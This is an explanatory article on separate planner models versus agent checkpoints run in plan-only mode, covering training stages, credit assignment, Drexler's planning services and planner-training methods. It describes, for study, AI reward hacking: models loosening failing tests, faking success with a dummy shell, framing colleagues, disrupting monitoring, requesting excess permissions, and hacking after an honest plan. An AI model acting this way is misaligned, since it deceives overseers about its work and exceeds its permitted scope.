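# Separate planner models versus reused agent models for generating plans

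## What is the choice between a separate planner and a reused agent model?

An AI planner is a model that turns a goal into a list of steps, which an executor then carries out. The executor can be another model, an ordinary program or a person. A developer can use one language model for both roles or a separate model for each. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for browsing the web that uses separate models. When asked to follow the top contributor to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, the planner writes two steps (open the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor), and the executor turns the first step into a click. The planner then rewrites the plan, because the page shows who the top contributor is only after the click.

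A developer who wants a planner can train a separate model, with its own weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds), to write plans rather than act. The developer can instead run its strongest agent in a plan-only mode, where instructions and tool limits let the model read and propose but not change anything. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ship coding agents with such a mode.

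The choice matters because developers train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks. This reward may instil agentic dispositions, which are trained tendencies to push a task to completion, for example by persisting, widening its scope or gaming the success test. A model with these tendencies might or might not write them into a plan that another model or a person executes. Direct comparisons of the two kinds of planner are scarce, and most published detail on training concerns agents.

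### How developers make an agent, and where a planner could branch off

A checkpoint is a model's weights saved at some point in training. An agent checkpoint is one trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to complete tasks through many actions, such as tool calls and code edits. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes the whole sequence of training stages.

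GLM-5 first learned, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a corpus of 27 trillion tokens. Mid-training then added about 1.5 trillion tokens of longer material, including whole code repositories and synthetic agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's actions and their results. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated example outputs, including chats, worked reasoning and coding-agent sessions. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempted problems in mathematics, science and code, and a judge model or an automatic check marked each answer right or wrong.

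The team turned to reinforcement learning on actions only after that, using more than 10,000 software-engineering environments as well as terminal tasks and hard web searches. This stage is outcome-based action training, in which the reward depends on the end result of the model's actions. Another round of reinforcement learning improved general answers. In a final step, distillation, the team used checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers to restore skills that later training had eroded.

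A developer could copy the weights between any two of these stages and train the copy as a planner. The obvious point is just before reinforcement learning on actions, when the model has not yet been rewarded for completing long tasks, though it has already had a lot of training in imitating agents. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA mid-training recipe in which agent trajectories make up 10% of the training data. In a 500-billion-token run, that was about 50 billion tokens, drawn from a collection of over a million trajectories with 30 million tool calls. The training loss covered only the agent's turns, not the tools' replies, so the model was trained to produce the agent's moves. The team filtered out shortcuts, such as an agent finding the solution in the project's version history or on the internet.

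Supervised fine-tuning can include a much larger share of agentic data. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a recipe for a compact model, raises the agentic share of the imitated tokens from 5.7% in the first fine-tuning stage to 68.9% in the last. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes building fine-tuning data by rejection sampling, which involves generating many attempts, scoring them against reward signals and keeping the good ones for the model to imitate. The examples are therefore selected for success before the model is rewarded for its own actions.

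A cleaner branch would have to come before mid-training. Singhal and colleagues note that pretraining corpora contain almost no agent interactions. They also tried a mid-training blend without the trajectories. After identical fine-tuning, the model trained on that blend scored 3.0 points below the full-blend model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and 6.6 points below it on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Both benchmarks measure acting, so they are a poor guide to how much a model that only writes plans would lose.

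In practice, the useful distinction is between training a model to imitate agents and rewarding it for its actions. Both *GLM-5* and *Nanbeige4.2-3B* apply reinforcement learning to answers before applying it to actions. Between these stages, the model has trained heavily on reasoning but has not yet been rewarded on long tasks. The distinction is still slightly blurred, because GLM-5's training on answers included questions that the model solves by calling external tools.

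### What a plan-only mode changes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists plan mode as one of the permission modes in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. These modes determine what the agent may do without asking the user. As of September 2026, Claude is instructed in plan mode to research and propose changes without making them. It can read files and run shell commands to explore the code, but the software blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Where Anthropic's auto mode is available, a second model reviews the exploratory commands by default; elsewhere, any command outside a read-only set needs the user's consent. The user can rewrite the finished plan in a text editor, send it back or approve it. Once the user approves it, the same session leaves plan mode and Claude starts editing.

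However, if the user started the session with permission bypass available, edits are not blocked before approval, and most planning commands run without a check by the reviewing model or a permission prompt. Plan mode then depends almost entirely on the model following its instructions.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists separate commands for switching the active conversation into plan mode (`/plan`), choosing a model (`/model`) and setting permissions (`/permissions`). OpenAI recommends the read-only permission setting for users who want to plan without making changes. In *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) describe Google's equivalent as a read-only mode that restricts the agent to a subset of its tools.

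Plan mode in these products changes the instructions, the permitted tools and usually the point at which a human has to agree, but not the model's weights. The same weights can still behave very differently under different instructions, and a block on edits holds whatever the model tends to do. But the tool limits restrict only tool calls, not the content of the plan, so a harmful step in the plan could do damage after approval, once the software permits edits.

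### Five ways to get a planner

A developer has more than two options. They can be ordered roughly by how much the planner's training has to do with results in the world, from least to most.

1. A planner that only imitates. The developer collects good plans and fine-tunes a model to reproduce them.
2. A planner rewarded by a judge. The model writes a plan, a person or another model reads and scores it, and reinforcement learning pushes the score up. Nobody carries out the plan first.
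3. A planner rewarded for its executor's results. The planner takes no actions itself, but its reward depends on whether the executor succeeds with the plan, so its claim to be separate is open to dispute.
4. An agent checkpoint with further fine-tuning. The developer trains a finished agent to write plans or to show restraint, which may remove its agentic dispositions or may only mask them, so that they vanish from ordinary tests and can return.
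5. An agent checkpoint used as it is, in plan-only mode.

Dedicated planners have their own weights, but their earlier training can differ widely. A dedicated planner could start from a pretrained model or from a checkpoint already trained to imitate a million agent trajectories.

A planner trained by imitation can still learn indirectly from task outcomes. Erdogan and colleagues had a demonstrator agent attempt web tasks, then used a reward model to keep the attempts that succeeded. A teacher model worked backwards from each success to a plan, tying every step to actions in the record, and the planner learned to imitate these plans. They used recorded attempts because plans that a teacher model writes without seeing one often fail to match how the websites work.

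OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a case where one model both planned and did the work. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex an empty repository, full access and a specification for a design tool. The model wrote a plan of milestones, then worked for about 25 hours and produced about 30,000 lines of code. It ran checks at each milestone and fixed any failures before moving on. Plan mode would have added a review between the plan and the first edit, but the same model would still have written the plan.

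### One database migration, planned two ways

Suppose a retailer wants to move its customer orders from an old database to a new one without losing any and with at most ten minutes of downtime.

With a planner that only imitates, an engineer supplies the goal, the table layout, the traffic figures and a list of the programs that use the database. The planner then writes a plan like the ones it learned from earlier migrations: back up the old database, create the new tables, copy the orders across, write each new order to both databases for a week, compare the two, switch the website over, and keep the old database for a month. Engineers, scripts or a separate agent carry this out. The planner includes the last step because the example plans had it, not because it was ever rewarded for a finished migration. If the engineer's list omits a nightly billing job that writes straight to the old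 tables, the plan will probably omit it too, and a model without training in using tools may be poor at searching for such jobs itself.

To use an unmodified agent checkpoint as the planner, the engineer opens the agent in the company's code, switches to plan mode and types the goal in a sentence. The agent searches the repository, reads the table definitions and may well find the billing job, since its training on coding tasks rewarded that kind of search. Its plan probably looks much like the dedicated planner's. If action training has affected the plan, the signs could be small. The plan might count the orders without comparing their contents, because a count is easier to pass. It might include a rewrite of the billing job that nobody requested, or a request for administrator credentials so that the agent doesn't have to stop and ask for them later. Each of these steps also has an innocent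 explanation, and an engineer skimming the plan might approve them all.

After approval, the same session carries out the plan. In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewing model still blocks production deploys and migrations by default. An executor that received its plan from a dedicated planner would need a similar safeguard.

### Drexler's planning services

The idea of planning without an agent is older than these products. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that even systems far beyond human ability could safely provide planning as a service. A service, as defined on the forum LessWrong, delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is engineering design. One component communicates with the client, another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications,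 and a core generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. No component is tasked with optimizing the world at large, and Drexler expects development to select against off-task activity because it reduces efficiency. For high-level strategy, he expects people to keep choosing among the options that such systems suggest.

The planner's training matters because Drexler's argument depends on what developers optimize each component for. He works through the case of advice. Let *p* be the chance that the client accepts a plan, *V* the value of the outcome if the client follows it and *V*₀ the value if the client does not. An adviser optimized for results maximizes *pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*₀. Whenever *V* is larger than *V*₀, that sum rises with *p*, so the adviser has an incentive to persuade the client, if necessary by distorting the costs and risks.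 An adviser optimized for results on the condition that the client accepts maximizes *V* alone, which removes the incentive to manipulate. Drexler does not claim this idea is new, and he warns that competition may favour seductive advice anyway. A planner rewarded by a judge has a related problem, because the judge's score is a form of acceptance.

An agent in plan-only mode takes a request, hands over a plan and waits, which is the role Drexler describes. But its weights come from optimization for results, which his argument about advice was meant to avoid. This training alone doesn't show that its plans are manipulative or overreaching. Drexler holds that reinforcement learning systems "need not produce agents", though he also calls the systems that reinforcement learning drives potentially dangerous.

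## What can training on actions carry over into the plans a model writes?

Drexler worried that an adviser optimized for results would shape its advice to bring about those results. Agent training creates a similar pressure, because agents often write a plan before they act, and training then rewards the plan along with the actions.

### How the reward reaches the plan

*Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, divides a rollout (one complete attempt at a task) into turns. In each turn, the model writes a thinking trace, takes an action such as a tool call, and receives an observation from its environment. After the last turn, the whole rollout receives a reward of 1 or 0. If there is a plan, it usually appears in or just after the first thinking trace.

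Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the attempts. As *DRACO* (2026) sets out, rollout *i* receives an advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ

where *R*ᵢ is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes each token in the rollout more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone. *PBSD* (2026) gives the update for an agent with many turns. Apart from a clipping rule that limits large changes, each rollout contributes

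*A*ᵢ × Σₖ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢₖ | *h*ᵢₖ)

Here *y*ᵢₖ is the *k*-th token the model wrote, *h*ᵢₖ is everything that came before it, and π is the probability the model gave that token. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make the token more probable. If the rollout begins with a plan, the sum splits in two:

*A*ᵢ × (sum over the plan's tokens + sum over all later tokens)

The same *A*ᵢ multiplies both parts. The formula has no term for whether the plan was wise or honest, or whether the model followed it. It excludes tool outputs because the model didn't write them, but it includes the plan.

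Over many rollouts, training makes a plan more likely if attempts that start with it succeed more often than average. This optimizes plans for their results, even if the developer never meant to train a planner. Consequence-invariant training would prevent this, because the effects of a model's outputs would never influence its updates.

The plan is a tiny part of the text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how reinforcement learning distributes credit, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A 300-token plan would be roughly 0.2% of that, yet each of its tokens gets the same multiplier as the tokens in the edit that fixed the bug.

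### Four attempts at one bug

Suppose an agent has to fix a program that fails a test because it drops the time zone from dates. The model makes four attempts, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass at the end.

| Rollout | Opening plan | What happens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Find where the program drops the time zone and fix it | The fix works | 1 | +1 |
| B | Loosen the failing test so that it accepts the current output | The weakened test passes | 1 | +1 |
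| C | Find where the program drops the time zone and fix it | A typing error breaks the fix | 0 | −1 |
| D | Rewrite the whole date module | The agent runs out of turns | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so a success has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a failure has −1.

Rollouts A and C open with the same plan after the same prompt, so their effects on the plan's tokens cancel out, ignoring the adjustments for rollout length that some versions of GRPO make. Training still pushes the model towards loosening the test and away from rewriting the module. The honest plan is not reinforced, because the model made a typing error while carrying it out.

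One group of four attempts is noisy, and with more attempts the honest plan of fixing the program would gain credit if it usually worked. But if loosening the test always passes and fixing the program passes half the time, loosening the test earns more credit in the long run.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive the optimum of such training when it includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum, the probability of each path through a problem is its starting probability multiplied by exp(*g*/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where *g* is the path's success rate and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model loosens the test in 5% of its plans. Those plans always succeed, while its honest plans succeed half the time. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds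 of loosening by *e*⁵, about 148, so the model loosens the test in about 89% of its plans. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but they also often use a smaller β or no penalty.

Cho and colleagues conclude from the same formula that training leaves the overall rate of safe behaviour unchanged if a path's safety is statistically independent of its success. They tested Qwen2.5 models that had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, using five sets of harmful prompts, and reported that safety was maintained or improved. This is plausible, since an unsafe path is rarely the easier way to solve an equation. But safety and success are not independent when cheating is the easier way to pass, as in rollout B.

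Finer credit assignment could help a little. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that a harmful step in a successful rollout gets credit for the success, while a useful step in a failed rollout takes some of the blame. Both *TRIAGE* and *DRACO* replace the single advantage with separate values for parts of the rollout, and Zhang counts 56 core methods for assigning credit more precisely. This could protect the sound plan in rollout C, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent rollout B. Zhang defines the credit for a step as the change in expected reward when the step is swapped for an alternative from the same starting state. By that measure, the plan to loosen the test earns its credit because it raises the chance of passing. Fixing rollout B requires a better test, or a judge that reads the steps and objects to loosening the test.

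### Knowledge, habits and goals

The update makes whatever text came before a reward more likely. That doesn't determine what the model has learned, and at least three different things could carry over into its plans. The retailer's database migration shows how they differ.

Knowledge of what works can carry over into plans. An agent that has moved a lot of data may have learned that a single long copying job tends to time out, so it plans to copy the orders in batches. This is a reason to use an agent as the planner. The agent may also have learned that a count of the orders will satisfy a careless check, but it can still propose a full comparison of their contents.

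Training on actions can also carry over habits, meaning defaults the model follows without weighing them. Training that rewards only finished tasks could make persistence a habit. In the migration plan, this might appear as a line telling the executor to switch to the administrator account if the copy fails for lack of permission, or as the lack of a step to stop and ask the engineer. A clear instruction to stop at any permission error could well suppress the habit.

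A model has a goal in the stronger sense if it chooses steps because they lead to an outcome it pursues across many tasks, and if it finds another route when one is blocked. A single odd step in a plan can't establish this. The evidence would be a pattern across many unrelated plans, such as steps that preserve the planner's own access after the work is over or that weaken monitoring, perhaps under misleading descriptions. If a reviewer removed one such step, the next draft would contain a different step with the same effect.

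When a model plans to loosen a failing test, it may merely have retrieved a trick it knows, it may loosen tests by default, or it may be pursuing a high score by any means available.

### Two experiments with exploitable tests

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, as in rollout B. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to hack in the company's own coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Golechha and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, couldn't see Anthropic's training process or weights, so they tried to reproduce the result with open models.

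The researchers used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose training process is fully public, and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models. The models wrote programs for coding contests in an environment with three deliberate loopholes, such as exiting the program with a code that signals success. Passing the tests counted four times as much toward the reward as writing the reasoning in the right format. In one version, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and told the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks, then ran reinforcement learning with no hints in the prompt.

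The models learned about specific hacks from the synthetic documents but hardly ever used them without hints in the prompt. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models trained on the documents mentioned these hacks 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. Both Olmo models hacked reliably only after reinforcement learning. The GPT-OSS models never learned to hack from the documents alone, though they did when the prompt described the loopholes.

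Wider misalignment was uneven. The team averaged six tests, including ones for disrupting a monitoring system and framing a colleague, into a single score. In the prompted version, the runs with the worst misalignment scored between 4.0% and 6.4%. With the documents, the Olmo runs scored between 5.7% and 12.8%, with most of the score coming from one test. The smaller Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another.

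These numbers are hard to attribute to reward hacking. The smaller Olmo model also drifted towards misalignment in a comparison run with the loopholes closed. The documents raised the scores of the larger Olmo model and GPT-OSS-120b before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues contrast this with the Anthropic result. The clearest case for an effect of reward hacking is the larger Olmo model, whose score rose significantly above its comparison run's.

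A different research team, also in 2026, trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on a much more varied set of exploitable coding tasks. No single trick worked on every task, and the team gave the models no documents about hacking beforehand, but the models found hacks on their own. GPT-OSS even replaced the computer's command shell with a dummy program that always reported success.

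The hacking spread to some new tasks. In an environment held out of training, where a model could speed up its work by using more processors than allowed, one model hacked more and more as training went on. But both models scored about zero on the six Anthropic tests, apart from some disruption of monitoring that Kimi had already shown before training. Partway through training, the team also added a stern instruction never to hack. The hacking rate dipped and then recovered, and the models still didn't become misaligned more widely.

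The team concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, which is closer to knowledge and habit than to a goal. In a maze task, the models could have found and exploited the file that calculated their reward, but they rarely looked for it. A model with a strong drive for reward would probably have looked. The team acknowledged that its training may have been too weak or too concentrated on software, and training Kimi was difficult. Both models did become misaligned when the team fine-tuned them on examples instead of using reinforcement learning.

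Both teams studied GPT-OSS-120b, and they largely agree about it. Golechha and colleagues found that reward hacking added little wider misalignment in the prompted version. In an accidental combination of prompts and documents, the model's misalignment score even fell. The evidence that reward hacking turns into broad bad intent therefore comes mainly from the Olmo runs and Anthropic's own models. The narrower claim that models learn to hack and carry some of that hacking into similar tasks has much better support.

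These results all concern actions or answers. Neither team asked a model to write a plan for someone else to carry out, so we don't know whether a model that hacks half its coding tasks would also write hacks into its plans.

Golechha and colleagues noticed that in some runs, the model worked through the problem honestly in its visible reasoning and then hacked anyway. This happened more in runs with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, though the team compared too few runs to be sure. The update formula allows this because an honest plan followed by a successful hack gets full credit. The mismatch is harmless if another model carries out the plan, because the plan itself is fine. It matters more in plan-only mode, where the engineer may approve a plan that the same model then doesn't follow.

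### Safety loss after ordinary agent training

Both experiments used tasks that the researchers had deliberately made exploitable. Other studies have measured whether agent training on ordinary, harmless tasks makes models more willing to help with harmful ones.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models to imitate successful web browsing and coding. The success rate of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary web tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%. On harmful web tasks, its completion rate rose from 23.8% to 61.9% and its refusal rate fell from 31.7% to 7.9%. Part of the rise in completions must come from greater competence, since a model has to be able to use a website to do harm with it. Qwen2.5-7B's completion rate on harmful web tasks rose from 14.3% to 57.1% even though its refusal rate also rose, from 3.2% to 12.7%.

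This training was supervised fine-tuning, so a dedicated planner built from a model that has already been trained to imitate agents might start out less likely to refuse.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning on actions. They trained Qwen and Llama models to answer questions by searching, and rewarded correct final answers. In ordinary use, the trained models refused harmful requests about as well as before, often by searching for something harmless instead. But when a short cue made them search before they could refuse, the safety of their search queries fell by up to about 69% relative to the original models. The trained models also kept making harmful searches, whereas the original models more often switched to safer ones.

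GRPO caused more of this damage than PPO, an older algorithm. Yang and colleagues suspect that GRPO's uniform credit is responsible, since it reinforces every token of a rollout whose queries closely mirror the request, but they didn't isolate the cause. They also found that training moved the models along a direction that already existed in the original models' internal activations, so it shifted an existing balance rather than creating a new harmful goal.

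Neither study tested plans. Harmful requests are also a different problem from overreaching plans for harmless requests, and a company that uses a planner on its own projects is more likely to face overreaching plans.

### Do the habits stay in their context?

There is a good argument that much of this wouldn't carry over into plans. Reinforcement learning makes tokens more likely in the contexts where they appeared during training. In agent training, those contexts are full of tool descriptions, error messages and test results, most of which may be missing from a request for a written plan. The team that trained Kimi and GPT-OSS saw much more hacking on software tasks than elsewhere, and Yang and colleagues saw the safety loss mostly when their cue was present.

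Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests both as a chatbot and as an agent. It refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. The main cause was the structured format in which agents receive descriptions of their tools. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text with the same meaning restored much of the model's internal separation between harmful and harmless requests. Replacing their words with nonsense while keeping the format had little effect. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has made the format itself a cue to act.

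On this view, plans written in response to an ordinary chat request should be relatively free of agentic habits. It is less clear whether this holds in plan-only mode, because the agent still has tools and so presumably receives their descriptions in the format that Pan and colleagues identified. If the agent's training rollouts began with plans, then training also rewarded planning at the start of a coding session. Although the instructions differ in plan-only mode, the context may closely resemble the first few turns of a rollout.

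A habit that appears only in certain contexts is also easy to miss in tests, and researchers call the harmful version conditional misalignment. A developer who checks plans from short chat prompts could find no problem and still see the habit in plan mode. One simple precaution would be to let the agent explore the code with its tools, then have it write the plan in a fresh prompt with the tool descriptions removed or written as plain text. Nobody seems to have tried this on plans, but Pan and colleagues' safeguard does something similar for refusals, and it raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models.

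### The nearest thing to a test of plans

Only one of these experiments asked models for anything like a plan. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested for instrumental goals, which are subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, that would help with almost any larger aim. Many of the 76 scenarios in its benchmark ask what the model would do. In one, an AI system helps to organize a climate conference that influential sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks for its planned actions, including any that people might not immediately notice. A judge model scores the answer.

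They ran the benchmark on 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. After supervised fine-tuning, 25.0% of the answers showed instrumental behaviour. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, raised the rate to 38.2%. During reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and code, the rate peaked at 46.1% around step 200 and then fell to 11.8% by the end. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end.

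This is decent evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning makes plans more power-seeking. The early rise is less certain than the final drop, because with 76 scenarios the margins of error are wide, and two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. Some of the later answers may also have hit the 1,024-token limit before reaching the planned actions, since reasoning models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning goes on.

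The study provides less evidence about agents. It rewarded correct answers, and as Alparslan and colleagues point out, such tasks offer little incentive to acquire resources or deceive anyone. Long tasks with tools offer more, because extra access can determine whether the model finishes. The scenarios are also designed to detect dramatic behaviour, so they would probably miss a request for unneeded administrator credentials halfway through a migration plan.

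A more direct test would have one model plan the same ordinary projects just before and just after reinforcement learning on actions. Reviewers who don't know which checkpoint wrote which plan could count the unrequested steps, weak checks and excess permissions. *GLM-5*'s developers trained on reasoning first and on actions afterwards, so they would have had both checkpoints.

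## How can a planner be trained without rewarding it for the results of actions?

In agent training, a single reward for the final result scales the training update for every token of the opening plan. A developer can avoid this by training the planner to imitate example plans, or by rewarding it based on the verdict of a judge who reads the plan before anyone carries it out. Researchers have built working planners both ways. It is less clear whether the training data reintroduce agentic dispositions, and most of the evidence on that comes from small models with deliberately planted quirks.

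### Imitating plans from successful runs

Plan-and-Act trains its planner to imitate plans that a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, derived from a demonstrator agent's successful runs. Erdogan and colleagues started with 1,113 training examples for WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as Reddit, GitLab and an online shop. GPT-4o also wrote new requests in the same style, and the demonstrator's attempts at these produced 923 more trajectories.

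Each successful run supplied about eight training examples for the executor, one per action, but only one plan for the planner. To get more plans, the team gave GPT-4o samples of existing request-plan pairs and had it write similar ones. This added 10,000 pairs in under an hour without anyone having to carry out the plans. The team then tested the model on held-out tasks and looked for patterns in its failures. A language model picked out the training examples relevant to those failures, and GPT-4o used them as seeds for another 5,000 plans.

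Erdogan and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.3-70B, one as the planner and one as the executor. Later versions added replanning after every action, then written reasoning before each plan or action. The table gives the percentage of the 165 test tasks that each combination completed.

| Planner | Untuned executor | Fully tuned executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Untuned Llama | 14.2 | 23.6 |
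| Tuned on the benchmark's own plans | 22.4 | 20.6 |
| Plus plans from the new trajectories | 24.2 | 30.3 |
| Plus 10,000 invented plans | 27.1 | 39.4 |
| Plus 5,000 plans aimed at failures | 29.6 | 43.6 |
| Plus replanning after every action | 44.2 | 53.9 |
| Plus written reasoning | not tested | 57.6 |

The planner tuned only on the benchmark's own examples overfitted to them, and its plans lowered the tuned executor's success rate from 37.0% with no plan to 20.6%. The invented plans and the replanning each added about 10 percentage points. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the same data, with reasoning, reached 53.3%, so model size mattered less than one might expect.

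The finished system also beat WebRL, the agent that supplied its demonstrations, which completed 49.1% of the tasks. But WebRL is a Llama model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to browse the web, so the planner still learned from an agent rewarded for the results of its actions. Results also shaped the planner's own training data. The team used a reward model to select which runs became plans, and used failures on held-out tasks to choose which kinds of plan to make more of.

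Training a planner to copy successes still pushes it toward tricks much less strongly than rewarding successes does. In the earlier example, a model loosens the failing test in 5% of its plans, and that trick always passes, while honest plans pass half the time. On average, 100 attempts would produce 5 successes that use the trick and 47.5 honest ones, so a planner that imitates the successes would loosen the test about 9.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning to the optimum took the same model to about 89%. However, repeating the filtering with each newly trained model as the next demonstrator doubles the odds of the trick every round, and seven rounds would bring its frequency to about 87%.

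### Imitating plans that nobody has run

A planner can learn from example plans that haven't been filtered for success. *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge* (Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi, 2026) describes a planner for factual questions that learned from plans alone, without answers or search results. The teacher model, GPT-5.2, wrote a plan for each of 1,596 questions, listing facts to look up and a few steps for combining them. It had strict instructions never to answer the questions.

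One of the questions was how long Elon Musk had been the chief executive of X Corp. The teacher's plan first looks up who the chief executive is and checks whether the name matches. It then looks up the start date and today's date and subtracts one from the other. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to reproduce plans like this. At test time, untuned copies of the same model read the search results, did the arithmetic and wrote the answer.

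SEAL-0 is a set of 111 questions that its makers refined until several strong models failed them repeatedly. With the trained planner, the system answered 10.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 6.3% when the untuned model wrote the plans from the teacher's instructions. When the untuned model reasoned at length before planning, the score fell to 3.6% because the model often produced malformed plans or got stuck in loops. Qwen3-8B without search or a separate plan scored 1.8%. The trained planner was also the fastest, taking 27.8 seconds per question compared with 41.1 for the untuned one.

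These percentages correspond to 12, 7, 4 and 2 correct answers. A gap of five questions could easily be chance, so the result shows that an inexpensive planner trained this way can work, but not that it plans much better. The result matters here mainly because of how the training data was selected. The teacher's plans were included if they were in the required form, whether or not they would have led to the right answer. The planner is still linked to action training through its teacher, GPT-5.2, a frontier model that people also use as an agent.

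### Rewards for the text of a plan

Imitation limits a planner to the kind of plans in its examples. With a judge, the planner can write its own plans and learn which ones score well. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to research plans, which would be slow and expensive to carry out and, in medicine, often unethical.

The training data came from published papers. Llama 4 Maverick extracted a research goal, a reference solution and a rubric from each paper. The rubric is a checklist of features a good plan should have. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked the best candidate from each paper and cut its rubric to ten items. Some items restate the goal, while others cover things it leaves out. For a goal about automatically improving the documentation of software tools, one item required a way to decide when to stop revising, to avoid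 overfitting.

The planner, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model acted as the grader and also saw the rubric and the reference solution. It counted an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and not wasting money or effort. The reward was

(satisfied items / all items) − (1 if the plan broke the format rules, otherwise 0)

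The rest of the training was ordinary GRPO, with eight plans per goal. Unlike in agent training, the reward depended only on the grader's judgment of the plan's text, not on whether the plan later succeeded.

Goel and colleagues then had 25 machine-learning experts spend 225 hours comparing plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the comparisons, and its plans scored an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. In 73% of cases they expected the trained model's plan to lead to better research, though nobody ran the experiments to check.

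The same experts found the new plans harder to carry out. The trained model won 36% of comparisons on feasibility, which covered unnecessary steps and complexity, and 44% on how clear the plan was to carry out. The grader probably caused this. During training, its scores for cost and effort kept improving, while Claude Sonnet 4, which played no part in the reward, judged that the plans were getting worse in that respect.

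The planner also learned other ways to raise its grader's scores. In early runs the plans grew much longer, since longer plans cover more rubric items and model graders tend to score longer text higher. The team therefore capped plans at 750 words. After about 120 training steps, the grader's overall scores kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with them. Plans from late in training contained superfluous details that may have inflated the grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 100.

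This is a mild version of the problem Drexler described, where an adviser that needs acceptance learns to win it. In the retailer's migration plan, the planner might add a second backup, a rehearsal of the rollback and a new monitoring dashboard, because each could satisfy an item on a checklist. To a reviewer, these extras would look much like the widened scope that action training might cause. A study that counts unrequested steps would therefore need to compare planners with the same judge training.

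### Approval in place of later rewards

Unlike a planner that writes one plan and receives one score, a planner that revises its plan over many rounds, or writes the checks that someone will later use to judge the work, can set things up for a later reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for such cases, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

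Let *s*ᵢ be the situation at step *i*, *a*ᵢ the action the model takes and *r* the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses *a*ᵢ to maximize

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + E[ Σⱼ γʲ⁻ⁱ *r*(*s*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ) ]

where E means the expected value, the sum runs over all later steps *j*, and γ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. The second term gives the model a reason to shape the future, including the circumstances in which it will earn its later rewards. MONA removes that term and maximizes

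*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The model can still learn to take steps with distant benefits, but only if the overseer can foresee those benefits.

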